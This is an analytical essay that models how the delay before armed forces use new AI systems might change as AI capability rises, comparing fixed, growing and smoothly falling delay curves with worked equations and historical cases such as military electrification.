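# How military fielding delay could change as AI becomes more capable

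## What fielding delay is and how to write it as a function of capability

Fielding delay is the time between when an AI capability first exists and when military units use it in operations. Armed forces rarely use the best existing AI system. They have to buy a system, connect it to military networks and data, test it and train people to use it, and AI developers build something better in the meantime. The delay matters for forecasting when AI will shift the balance of power between countries, because AI may be able to do a job years before an army uses it for that job.

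The simplest way to model the delay is as a fixed number of years. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, notes that sufficiently capable systems might shorten the path to use by helping with their own deployment. If so, the delay is a function of capability, and a forecaster has to choose the shape of that function.

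### Where the delay starts and ends

Fielding delay starts when the capability exists at the frontier, meaning in the best AI system anywhere. That system will probably still be inside the company that built it, so any months between internal development and public release count towards the delay.

The end of the delay is harder to define, because people can mean different things when they say a military "has" a technology. They may mean access, where the force holds a contract and has the model running on a network cleared for its data. They may mean routine use, where ordinary units rely on the system in their daily work. Or they may mean reorganisation, where the force has changed its units, training and doctrine (the written principles for how it fights) because of what the AI can do.

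Getting from access to routine use can take a good deal of work, depending on the system. A chatbot account needs little. When AI is built into mission systems, the program office is responsible for integrating it, verifying it, sustaining it and planning its upgrades, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). Reorganising to use the system is a separate process and can lag well behind. Early laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam well before they became central to operations (Kreps 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). India deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures for using it.

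The length of the delay depends heavily on which event counts as fielding. Suppose a developer builds a model that can plan supply convoys as well as an experienced staff officer. Eight months later, an army has the model on its classified network. After four years, most brigades plan their convoys with it. After nine years, the army has cut its planning staffs and rebuilt its supply battalions around faster planning. Analysts could correctly report a delay of eight months, four years or nine years.

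Forecasts of AI generally also depend on the end point chosen. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the start of wider social change, and they attribute much confusion to conflating the three. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Not all of those 69 years can be deployment time, because changes of wording alone can move answers in that survey by ten to fifteen years, but the choice of end point clearly accounts for much of the gap.

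The fielding delay L ends at routine use. Access is too early an endpoint, since an unused contract changes nothing in a war, and reorganisation is too gradual to have an obvious date. The boundary of routine use is also unclear. Kreps describes "shadow" adoption, in which soldiers take up commercial tools without formal approval. Such use would be routine if a whole brigade did it every day, but not if one soldier improvised on an exercise.

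### The equation

With these definitions the date at which a system enters use is

T = t + L(x)

Here t is the date the system became available at the frontier, x is its capability, L(x) is the delay in years for a system of that capability, and T is the fielding date. If a system with x = 4 becomes available in year 2 and the delay for systems of that capability is five years, units use it in year 7.

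Writing the delay as L(x) assumes that it depends only on the capability of the system being fielded. This is a simplification, because a better model might arrive during the wait and help finish the testing, and the delay would then depend on later capability too. It is also possible that only AI the armed forces already use can shorten the delay. In that case, the delay depends on fielded capability, y, rather than on the frontier, x. Fielded capability is the level of the best system whose fielding date has passed, while the frontier is the level of the best system that exists.

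### Putting capability on a scale

L(x) is meaningful only if x has units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that statements about rates and gaps need an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI provides such a scale, but three candidates are still worth comparing.

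The length of task that an AI can complete is the best known of them. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration at which an agent should succeed half the time. In one version of the calculation, the odds of success p on a task that takes a person h minutes follow

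log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(h)

where α measures the AI's ability and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂(h) = α/β. Each doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to the same gain in α. This is a reason to count in doublings and not in hours. Counting in hours gives strange results anyway: by Lewis's reckoning, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models released less than three months apart, would exceed all the progress that came before it.

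Doublings of the time horizon are not perfectly equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line, which is mildly reassuring for systems already well past it.

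The doubling time also seems more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole analysis, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings had a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

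This scale leaves out a great deal that matters for military use. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, and models fail half their attempts at the stated horizon, which would be a poor standard for a weapon. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These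 ratios are rough because the estimates are extrapolated from another index, not measured directly by METR. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or two and a half years of progress at two doublings a year. If military work is as messy as research work, a capability could appear on the benchmark years before a staff officer could use it.

A second candidate is the share of tasks that AI can do acceptably. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimates such success rates from thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on labour-market tasks, and relates them to how long each task takes. The measure covers far more kinds of work than software. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep doubling, and the last few percent may be the hardest. An average also doesn't show which tasks remain, and a force could automate 90% of its tasks by count and still lack the one on which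 an operation depends. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) lists military uses of AI that range from logistics and business processes to cyber operations, command and control, and weapon systems.

The third is the speed-up of AI research, meaning how much faster capabilities improve than they did before AI helped to develop them. Anthropic uses a threshold of this sort in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how close the company was to the threshold, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence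 that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the central estimate as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

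Research speed-up is an awkward choice for x because it describes the frontier's pace, not its level. It could stay at two for years while the systems became far more capable. It also comes from AI laboratories, and an army can learn little from a laboratory's speed about whether a model can run its supply depots.

All three scales miss properties that determine whether a unit can depend on a system. Defence agencies often grade a technology by its readiness level, on a scale from basic research to proven use. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that an AI model might reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Neither readiness levels nor task-length scores explicitly account for data quality or human trust.

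Capability has no true scale, but fielding dates don't depend on which scale is used. If the delay is six years for a system that appears in year 2 and three years for one that appears in year 4, units get them in years 8 and 7 respectively, whatever numbers are assigned to the two systems' capabilities. The choice of scale does affect claims such as "the delay falls by a tenth with each doubling" and any statement about the size of a capability gap. Doublings of task length are the most convenient unit for such claims because they have no ceiling and a record going back to 2019, but they are still a convention.

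### A lag in years and a gap in capability

A force can be behind the frontier by a number of years or by a number of doublings, and these can move differently. If the delay is fixed at L years, units at date t have the system that was at the frontier L years earlier. The capability gap is then

x(t) − y(t) = x(t) − x(t − L)

which is simply the progress that the frontier made during the last L years. With steady progress of r doublings a year the gap is rL, and it stays constant. If progress speeds up, more doublings fit into the same L years. The gap grows while the lag does not change by a day.

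METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a sense of the size of this effect. It reports the doubling time of the task horizon over three periods, and from each we can calculate how much the horizon would grow during a one-year lag.

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings in a one-year lag | Frontier task length relative to fielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
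| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times |

An army that stayed one year behind throughout would have gone from a modest handicap to a large one, even though its delay never grew. The exact figures depend on METR's choice of tasks, but both its older and newer task sets show the acceleration. The older set gives 165 and 109 days for the two later periods.

The same arithmetic applies between two countries. If one fields AI after three years and its rival after five, the rival is always two years behind. That gap is four doublings if capability doubles twice a year, and eight if it doubles four times a year.

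### The reference case

To compare different shapes of L(x) it helps to hold everything else still. In the reference case the frontier follows

x = 2t

with t in years from now and x in doublings above today's frontier, so today's best system has x = 0. Two doublings a year means a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's long-run figure and slower than its recent ones. Every system available up to year 0 takes six years to reach units.

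The target is a capability ten doublings above today's frontier, a factor of 1,024. If today's frontier system could complete tasks that take one eight-hour day, the target system could complete tasks that take about four working years. At two doublings a year, the frontier reaches the target in year 5. With no delay, units would also have it in year 5, and they cannot have it sooner under any form of L(x). These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, and the six years is a round figure, not a measurement of any country's forces.

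The forms of L(x) differ only in how the six-year delay changes as capability rises above today's level. In the fixed form, the delay stays at six years regardless of capability, though in one variant it grows. In the smooth form, the delay shrinks gradually with each doubling of capability, possibly towards a floor that no gain in AI capability removes. In the threshold form, the delay stays at six years until capability reaches a certain level, then drops abruptly. In the bootstrapping form, the delay depends on y instead of x, so AI already in military use shortens the wait for later systems.

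## Why the delay might stay fixed or even grow

With a fixed delay of six years, units have the reference case's target in year 11, since the frontier reaches it in year 5. Fielded capability follows the frontier's path six years late:

y(t) = x(t − 6) = 2(t − 6)

Units therefore stay 12 doublings behind. If the best system today can complete a task that takes a person eight hours, the systems in routine military use can complete tasks that take a person about seven seconds.

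If the delay stays fixed at six years, systems enter use in the order in which they appeared, so a newer system cannot overtake an older one. The delay also makes up more of the total wait as AI progress speeds up. If the frontier gained four doublings a year instead of two, it would reach the target in year 2.5 instead of year 5, and units would have it in year 8.5 instead of year 11. Doubling the pace of AI would bring fielding forward by less than a quarter, and units could not have the target before year 6 however fast AI improved.

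### Davidson's procurement argument

In his post *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also modelled how fast AI could take off, predicts that an explosion in AI capability would make technology in general advance much faster, but that armed forces would still be slow to adopt it. He concludes that if technology advanced 30 times faster than in recent history and the procurement delay stayed at three years, a military's equipment would be about a century out of date.

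The US military spends about $1 trillion a year. Davidson suggests that someone with technology 30 to 100 years ahead could defeat it for a hundredth of that, or $10 billion. That someone could be a private company or a clique inside the government that bypasses normal procurement. No legitimate actor would take this opportunity, because only the military has the authority to buy weapons, and it is slow.

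The century comes from multiplying 30 by three, which gives 90 years of progress at the old rate. This is correct once the fast period has lasted as long as the delay. Before then the lag is smaller. If progress speeds up by a factor k and the delay is L, then after s years of fast progress (with s less than L) the lag in old-rate years is

ks + (L − s)

With Davidson's numbers, a military would have some warning, but its lag would grow from 3 years at the start to 32 after only one year, 61 after two and 90 after three.

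The multiplication also works only if every technology that matters in war speeds up 30 times. Software might, but engines, explosives and ship hulls need physical tests and factories. If they improved only three times faster, a three-year delay would mean missing nine years of progress in those areas, measured at today's rate.

The step from old equipment to a cheap victory is much harder to justify, and the post offers no calculation for it. If a 100-year lead lets $10 billion match $1 trillion, the fighting power a dollar buys must grow by about 4.7% with each year of progress at the old rate. At that rate, a 30-year lead lets each dollar buy only four times as much fighting power, so the challenger needs about $250 billion. For a 30-year lead to let $10 billion match $1 trillion, the growth has to be nearly 17% a year. Fighting power per dollar has no agreed measure, so it is hard to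 say which rate is closer to the truth.

Colonial armies in the late nineteenth century used rifles and machine guns to beat much larger forces, but a modern military with outdated equipment would still have nuclear missiles, and even old ones can destroy a city. An outside challenger would have to disable the missiles or deter their use. A clique inside the government might already control them, but then its plan looks more like a coup than a war. The $1 trillion is also only one year's budget, while the force it sustains took decades to build.

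Past forecasts of war-winning inventions are a further reason for doubt. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) collects predictions about electricity from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including electric rays that would revolutionise warfare but never appeared. Electricity changed war through communications, searchlights, gun aiming and, above all in the two world wars, the mass production of ordinary weapons. If AI works in the same way, the advantage goes to whoever can use it in many places at once, which is hard to do with $10 billion.

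The challenger also needs time to build things. Its weapons will contain the technology that existed when it fixed their design, so its lead depends on the difference between its own delay and the military's:

lead = k(L_military − L_challenger)

If progress is 30 times faster and the military takes three years to field new technology, a challenger that needs only one year has a 60-year lead. One that needs two and a half years has a 15-year lead, and one that needs three years has none. Ding and Dafoe report that Britain had 154 aircraft in August 1914 and that four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. That build-up was very fast, but it still took years, even though Britain had an industrial base and no need to hide what it was doing. Davidson's scenario may also include much faster manufacturing, which would shorten the challenger's delay. The argument is more convincing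 for cyberattacks, which need no factory, than for anything that has to be assembled.

The remaining premise is that procurement would stay slow throughout. Davidson bases this on what people in Washington tell him, and his remedies assume that the delay can change. He wants to make procurement much faster, probably through automation, or else hold back technological progress until procurement is fast and safe. He also wants better monitoring for secret weapons programmes.

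Some evidence suggests that the military is already adapting. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than most civilian sectors. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats adoption as a race, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can have their funding reviewed. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic instead of choosing one supplier, and it has since given frontier AI tools to millions of personnel. In February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a national security risk, and less than a day later US forces reportedly used the company's Claude model in launching operations in Iran.

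Many of Sullivan's examples concern access to software, which is the quick part of fielding. They don't show that the Pentagon can buy aircraft or missiles any faster. If progress became 30 times faster, a military would also have to cut its delay from three years to about five weeks to keep the gap at three years of progress at the old rate.

Davidson is right that the same delay becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up, and that anyone with a much shorter delay gains a lead. The claim that $10 billion would be enough needs much more support.

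### Speed limits that capability does not remove

Davidson assumes slow adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give reasons why adoption might stay slow however capable AI becomes. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, lists the steps as they see them: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to support that use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every step has speed limits.

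Self-driving cars illustrate one limit on product development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many cars on the road until smaller trials had gone well. Another limit is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system can't learn it from documents. What the system picks up in one organisation may not carry over to the next.

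Habits and structure limit how much people use AI. Narayanan's slides on the essay report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to current use, but they show how far routine use can lag behind access.

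Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In the fielding equation, this would mean that x has no effect on L.

"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly excludes military AI from its analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Applying the paper's view to armed forces is therefore an inference, and Sullivan thinks it is a bad one. Companies hold back partly because their failures bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Much of the harm from military failures falls on taxpayers and on civilians in war zones, and secrecy makes those failures harder to see.

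Other limits may be tighter in the military. A company can watch how its product performs every day, but an army at peace rarely sees how a weapon performs in battle. Sullivan describes a programme in Ukraine that lets foreign companies test weapons at the front, where they get feedback almost immediately and don't wait months for permits. Companies can learn quickly there because Ukraine is at war, regardless of how capable the AI is. So the delay might differ between wartime and peacetime without changing as AI becomes more capable.

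*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), a more recent statement of the authors' position, also leaves room for the delay to change. It expects AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change to do more to set the pace. However, it treats bottlenecks as something to study and reform. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, the question is whether drug testing could become faster. A military equivalent would be a legislature that changes its budget rules and cuts the delay from six years to four, so that units have the target in year 9. This would still count as a fixed delay, because a more capable system would arrive no sooner than a less capable one, but the delay would be shorter.

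### Evidence from electricity

Ding and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion about armed forces. They study general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, which keep improving, have many uses, and depend on changes in other technologies to deliver their benefits. When such a technology changes how effectively armed forces fight, Ding and Dafoe call the process a general-purpose military transformation. They expect it to take decades, to act through many applications, and to raise industrial production as well as improve weapons. They also expect it to favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology.

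Their evidence comes from the electrification of armed forces. The table lists their dates and the number of years between first military use and widespread adoption.

| Technology | First military use | Widespread adoption | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Radio, air forces | 1916–1918 | 1938 (Germany) | 20 to 22 |
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | Early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) | About 40 |
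| Submarines, leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 |

Ding and Dafoe include submarines as a contrast, a narrow technology with few other uses, and conclude that narrow technologies reach the battlefield sooner. By their own dates, though, the British navy adopted radio about as quickly as the leading navies adopted submarines. The lags are longer when a technology spreads to another branch, or when the count starts at the original discovery. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, 26 years before the British navy's network was widespread and 50 years before the German air force had complete radio equipment. These dates fit the claim that a general-purpose technology takes decades to spread through a whole military, but they are weaker evidence that any single application takes decades.

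The dates also combine the wait for a technology to work well enough with the wait for the military to adopt it. Aircraft radio in the First World War was very ineffective, so air forces were partly waiting for better radios. Fielding delay should start only when a good enough radio exists. The US Navy is a clearer example of institutional delay. It could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority on board. Better radios would not have removed their resistance and might have increased it.

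Differences between countries lasted too. Before the First World War, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and promoted a domestic industry. Russia still relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make replacements when the war cut off imports. One of its two main armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. But Russia's best submarines were as good as foreign ones, so its problem was probably not a general inability to adopt new weapons. In a fixed-delay model, each country therefore has its own constant delay, which depends on its civilian industry.

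Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timeline as electricity, starting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, the slow period could last until around the 2050s. They add in a footnote that adoption may be getting faster in general, and some evidence suggests that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones. They also warn against generalising from a single case. Another limitation of the case is that electricity could not do any of the work of electrifying a navy, such as retraining gun crews or redesigning ships.

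### Whether cheap labour loosens the limits

AI might be able to do some of that work. This is the basis of the reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious organisations, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and it counts the military among the adopters that matter most. It also points out that people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institution. In one study it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals were still struggling with purpose-built prediction tools.

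The reply also attributes many speed limits to the limitations of today's workers and AI. Self-driving cars took decades to learn to drive, but a teenager learns in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less practice on the road. The AI Futures Project expects AI to provide intellectual and bureaucratic help, and superintelligent AI to overcome some barriers itself, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

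The disagreement is over how much of the delay is labour. Someone has to write test plans, connect the software to old databases, prepare security paperwork and produce training courses. If AI can do this work cheaply, an office that needed a year might need a month. But extra labour does very little to shorten other parts of the delay. Budgets follow an annual cycle, a live-fire trial needs a range, weapons and suitable weather, and commanders may want to see a system work through several exercises before they rely on it.

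*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives two reasons why cheap AI labour may help less than its low cost suggests. Earlier technology has already sped up much of the easy work, so what remains is often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. In competitive fields such as legal services, both sides can also use the gains to produce more in an arms race. The same could happen in procurement. If contractors can write bids and legal protests for almost nothing, the office that reviews them may get ten times as many, and the delay could grow.

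Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. This caveat matters more now than when they wrote it in 2025, because AI is measurably speeding up AI research. The case for a constant delay seems strong for the steps that depend on budgets, physical trials and authority, but for paperwork and integration it rests mostly on experience from before AI could do that kind of work.

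### Why faster progress can lengthen the wait

An army that could field a system now may still choose to wait because a better one is coming. In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that buyers who expect a technology to improve quickly have good reason to postpone buying it. Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman formalized this in 1984. In their model, a firm adopts the best available technology once its own has fallen far enough behind, and faster expected progress can make it wait longer. In 1998 Hossein Farzin, Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort treated the timing and size of improvements as random. This uncertainty adds another reason to wait, since a buyer who commits now gives up the chance to see what comes next before choosing.

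The simplest version has one irreversible purchase. A system costs I, and the version on sale in year t is worth V(t) to the army over its lifetime. V grows at a rate g as the technology improves, but the army keeps whichever version it buys. It discounts the future at a rate r. (In this model r is a discount rate and not the pace of AI progress.) The army chooses the purchase date t that maximises

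e^(−rt) (V(t) − I)

Waiting slightly longer costs the army rV, because the benefits start later. It gains gV, because the system on sale improves, and rI, because the army pays later. The best time to buy is when the cost and the gains are equal, so that rV = gV + rI, or

V = I × r / (r − g)

With a discount rate of 10%, the army should wait until the system is worth 1.25 times its cost if its value grows at 2% a year, and 5 times its cost if its value grows at 8%. How long that takes depends on what the system is worth at the start.

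| Value of the system at the start | Wait at 2% growth | Wait at 8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Half its cost | 46 years | 29 years |
| Equal to its cost | 11 years | 20 years |
| Twice its cost | None | 11 years |

When the system is worth its price, faster progress lengthens the wait from about 11 years to 20. When it is worth twice its price, faster progress turns an immediate purchase into an 11-year wait. But when it is worth only half its price, faster progress shortens the wait, because the technology has to improve before the army has any reason to buy it. With these growth rates, faster progress delays the purchase of systems worth more than about 79% of their price and brings forward the purchase of systems worth less than that.

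An army that waits 20 years buys the newest version, which may reach units quickly. But the army has gone without a capability that was on sale in year 0. No unit ever uses the year-0 version, so the delay has to be measured from year 0 until units have something at least as good, which is 20 years.

The formula breaks down when progress is so fast that g is higher than r. The army then never buys, because next year's version is always worth waiting for. Real armies do buy, partly because they might have to fight before the better version arrives. An army that expects a war soon should care much less about what will be on sale in a decade, and a higher discount rate is a crude way to represent this. At 8% growth, raising the discount rate from 10% to 20% cuts the wait from 20 years to about 6.

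Many military purchases are not final, and then the result changes. Suppose that an army can upgrade to the frontier whenever it likes, at a cost c each time, and that each year spent one doubling behind costs one unit. Here g is the pace of the frontier in doublings a year. If upgrades are n years apart, the gap rises from zero to gn and averages gn/2, so the average yearly cost is

c/n + gn/2

This is lowest when n = √(2c/g). Suppose an upgrade costs 8 units, as much as staying one doubling behind for eight years. At one doubling a year, the army upgrades every 4 years and is 4 doublings behind just before each upgrade. At four doublings a year, it upgrades twice as often, every 2 years, but is 8 doublings behind just before each upgrade. To keep the gap at 4 doublings at that pace, the cost of an upgrade would have to fall from 8 to 2, and the army would then upgrade every year.

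In the reference case, waiting for these upgrades adds to the six-year delay. At two doublings a year and a cost of 8, the best interval between upgrades is about 2.8 years. The target system could therefore reach units as early as year 11, or as late as nearly year 14 if it just misses an upgrade and has to wait for the next.

A warship, a crewed aircraft or a reorganisation of the whole force is close to the single purchase. A navy, for example, cannot cheaply replace a hull when a better design comes along. A language model on a classified network is closer to the repeated upgrade, and so are small drones that an army buys in batches and expects to lose. Many systems combine the two. A ship may serve for decades while its software changes every few months, provided that the designers left enough power, computing and open connections; otherwise the software is as hard to replace as the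 hull.

*The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) recommends something close to this split for the US military. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, would use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, but would delay any reorganisation around AI until its operators trust it. In the 1950s the US Army replaced its regiments with battle groups designed for nuclear battlefields, known as the Pentomic Army. The process took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions. In the early 2000s the Army began to redesign its forces around the automated vehicles of the Future Combat Systems programme, then cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars.

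In both cases the new technology turned out to be less useful than the Army expected. This supports Farzin, Huisman and Kort's argument that uncertainty makes a final commitment costly, but neither case is an example of buying too early and missing a better version. Plummer also admits that the Pentagon's slowness may be mostly bureaucratic inertia. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such inertia from sensible waiting.

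Greater capability does not lengthen the wait in either model. In the single-purchase model, a system that is worth more at the start has a shorter wait or none. In the upgrade model, the interval depends only on the pace of progress and the cost of an upgrade, so it stays the same at the reference case's steady pace, however capable the systems become.

Rising capability would itself lengthen the delay only if more capable systems were harder to field. This is plausible, because a system that can do more has more ways to fail. The AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that complex, opaque models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. Their example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. New versions can also interrupt testing. If a full test takes six months and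 testers start again with each new version, they will never finish once versions come out every four months.

If each doubling of capability added 0.2 years, the delay in the reference case would be

L(x) = 6 + 0.2x

The target would then take eight years to reach units, arriving in year 13. Fielded capability would grow by about 1.4 doublings a year while the frontier grew by two. In that year, units would be 16 doublings behind the frontier, compared with 12 under the fixed delay, and the gap would still be growing.

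## A delay that falls smoothly as capability rises

More capable AI could shorten the delay in two ways. It may be easier to fit into a military organisation, because it needs less custom software and can learn local procedures from ordinary instructions. It may also do some of the fielding work itself. A smoothly falling delay with a floor allows for both effects, because part of the delay shrinks with each doubling, while the rest stays fixed to reflect the speed limits described in the previous section.

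### Three curves with a floor

The exponential form is

L(x) = F + C e^(−kx)

F is the floor in years, C is the compressible part of today's delay (the part that AI can shorten), and k sets how fast that part shrinks. With a floor of one year, five compressible years and k = 0.2, the curve is

L(x) = 1 + 5e^(−0.2x)

The delay starts at six years. Each doubling of task length removes about 18% of the remaining compressible delay, so the compressible part halves every 3.5 doublings. Because x counts these doublings, the compressible part is also a power law in task length. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed a similar pattern in aircraft factories, where each doubling of cumulative output cut the labour per aircraft by a constant fraction.

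The delay could also follow a power law in the number of doublings, which falls more slowly in the long run:

L(x) = F + C(1 + x/m)^(−p)

Here m sets how many doublings it takes for the delay to fall substantially, and p sets how steeply it falls. With p = 1 and m = 5, the curve starts at six years and initially falls as fast as the exponential. But the first halving of the compressible part takes five doublings, the second ten and the third twenty.

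| Doublings above today's frontier | Exponential delay | Power-law delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 5 | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a reason to expect an exponential curve in some cases and a power law in others. In its model, a learner meets one situation after another, and its level of learning is the probability that it has already mastered the next one. The learning curve is exponential if all situations are equally common, and a power law if a few are common and the rest form a long tail of rare ones. By analogy, the exponential suits a force whose main problem is connecting a hundred similar databases, while the power law suits one delayed by odd problems that each occur once, such as an undocumented radio on a single class of ship.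 This is only an analogy, because Novikov's curves describe repeated practice rather than gains in AI capability.

A third form divides the compressible work by the speed at which AI lets people do it:

L(x) = F + W / s(x)

W is the time the compressible work takes at today's speed, and s(x) is the speed relative to today. Setting s(x) = e^(0.2x) gives the exponential curve above, and setting s(x) = 1 + x/5 gives the power law. This form is useful because analysts can measure its parts separately. They can get W and F from programme schedules, and s from trials in which staff do the same fielding tasks with and without AI. Each stage can also have its own speed.

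The stages are hard to sort into compressible and fixed time. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, attributes slow military integration to high standards for reliability and security and to the need for extensive testing and changes in doctrine and training. Most of these requirements involve both kinds of time. For example, AI might write a training course in an afternoon, but soldiers would still need weeks to take it.

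Without measurements of individual stages, analysts would have to fit a curve to the total delays of systems with different capabilities. Even with good data, they might learn little about the floor. Suppose today's systems take six years to field and systems three doublings more capable take four. The exponential form fits both numbers with any floor below four years, but each floor gives a different prediction for the target.

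| Assumed floor | Value of k that fits | Predicted delay for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.14 | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 0.17 | 1.9 years |
| 3 years | 0.37 | 3.1 years |

The systems also have to be comparable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. A curve fitted to both would mix the effect of the setting with the effect of capability.

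Recent data can also make the delay seem to fall faster than it does. If two systems appear in the same year and one takes two years to field while the other takes six, an analyst looking three years after they appear sees only the two-year delay.

### When a newer system overtakes an older one

In the reference case, the exponential form gives the target a delay of 1 + 5e^(−2), or about 1.7 years. The frontier reaches the target in year 5, so military units have it in year 6.7, more than four years earlier than under a fixed delay.

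Substituting x = 2t gives the fielding date of every system that appears from year 0 onwards:

T = t + 1 + 5e^(−0.4t)

The year-0 system arrives in year 6, but the year-1 system arrives in year 5.4. The newer system has overtaken the older one because its delay is more than a year shorter. In general,

dT/dt = 1 + dL/dt

so T falls as t rises whenever the delay shrinks by more than one year per year. Researchers who plan routes through networks use the same condition. *Geometry helps in routing scalability* (2024) explains that travellers arrive in the order they left as long as travel time never falls faster than the clock advances. Roads normally meet this condition. Flights may not, since a passenger can gain by waiting for a faster one.

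If the frontier gains g doublings a year, the exponential form gives

dT/dt = 1 − gkCe^(−kx)

Overtaking therefore continues as long as the compressible part of the delay, Ce^(−kx), is longer than 1/(gk) years. In the reference case this threshold is 1/(2 × 0.2), or 2.5 years. The compressible part falls from 5 years to 2.5 in year 1.7, when x is about 3.5. The system that appears then has a delay of 3.5 years and reaches units in year 5.2, before any other system with a shortened delay.

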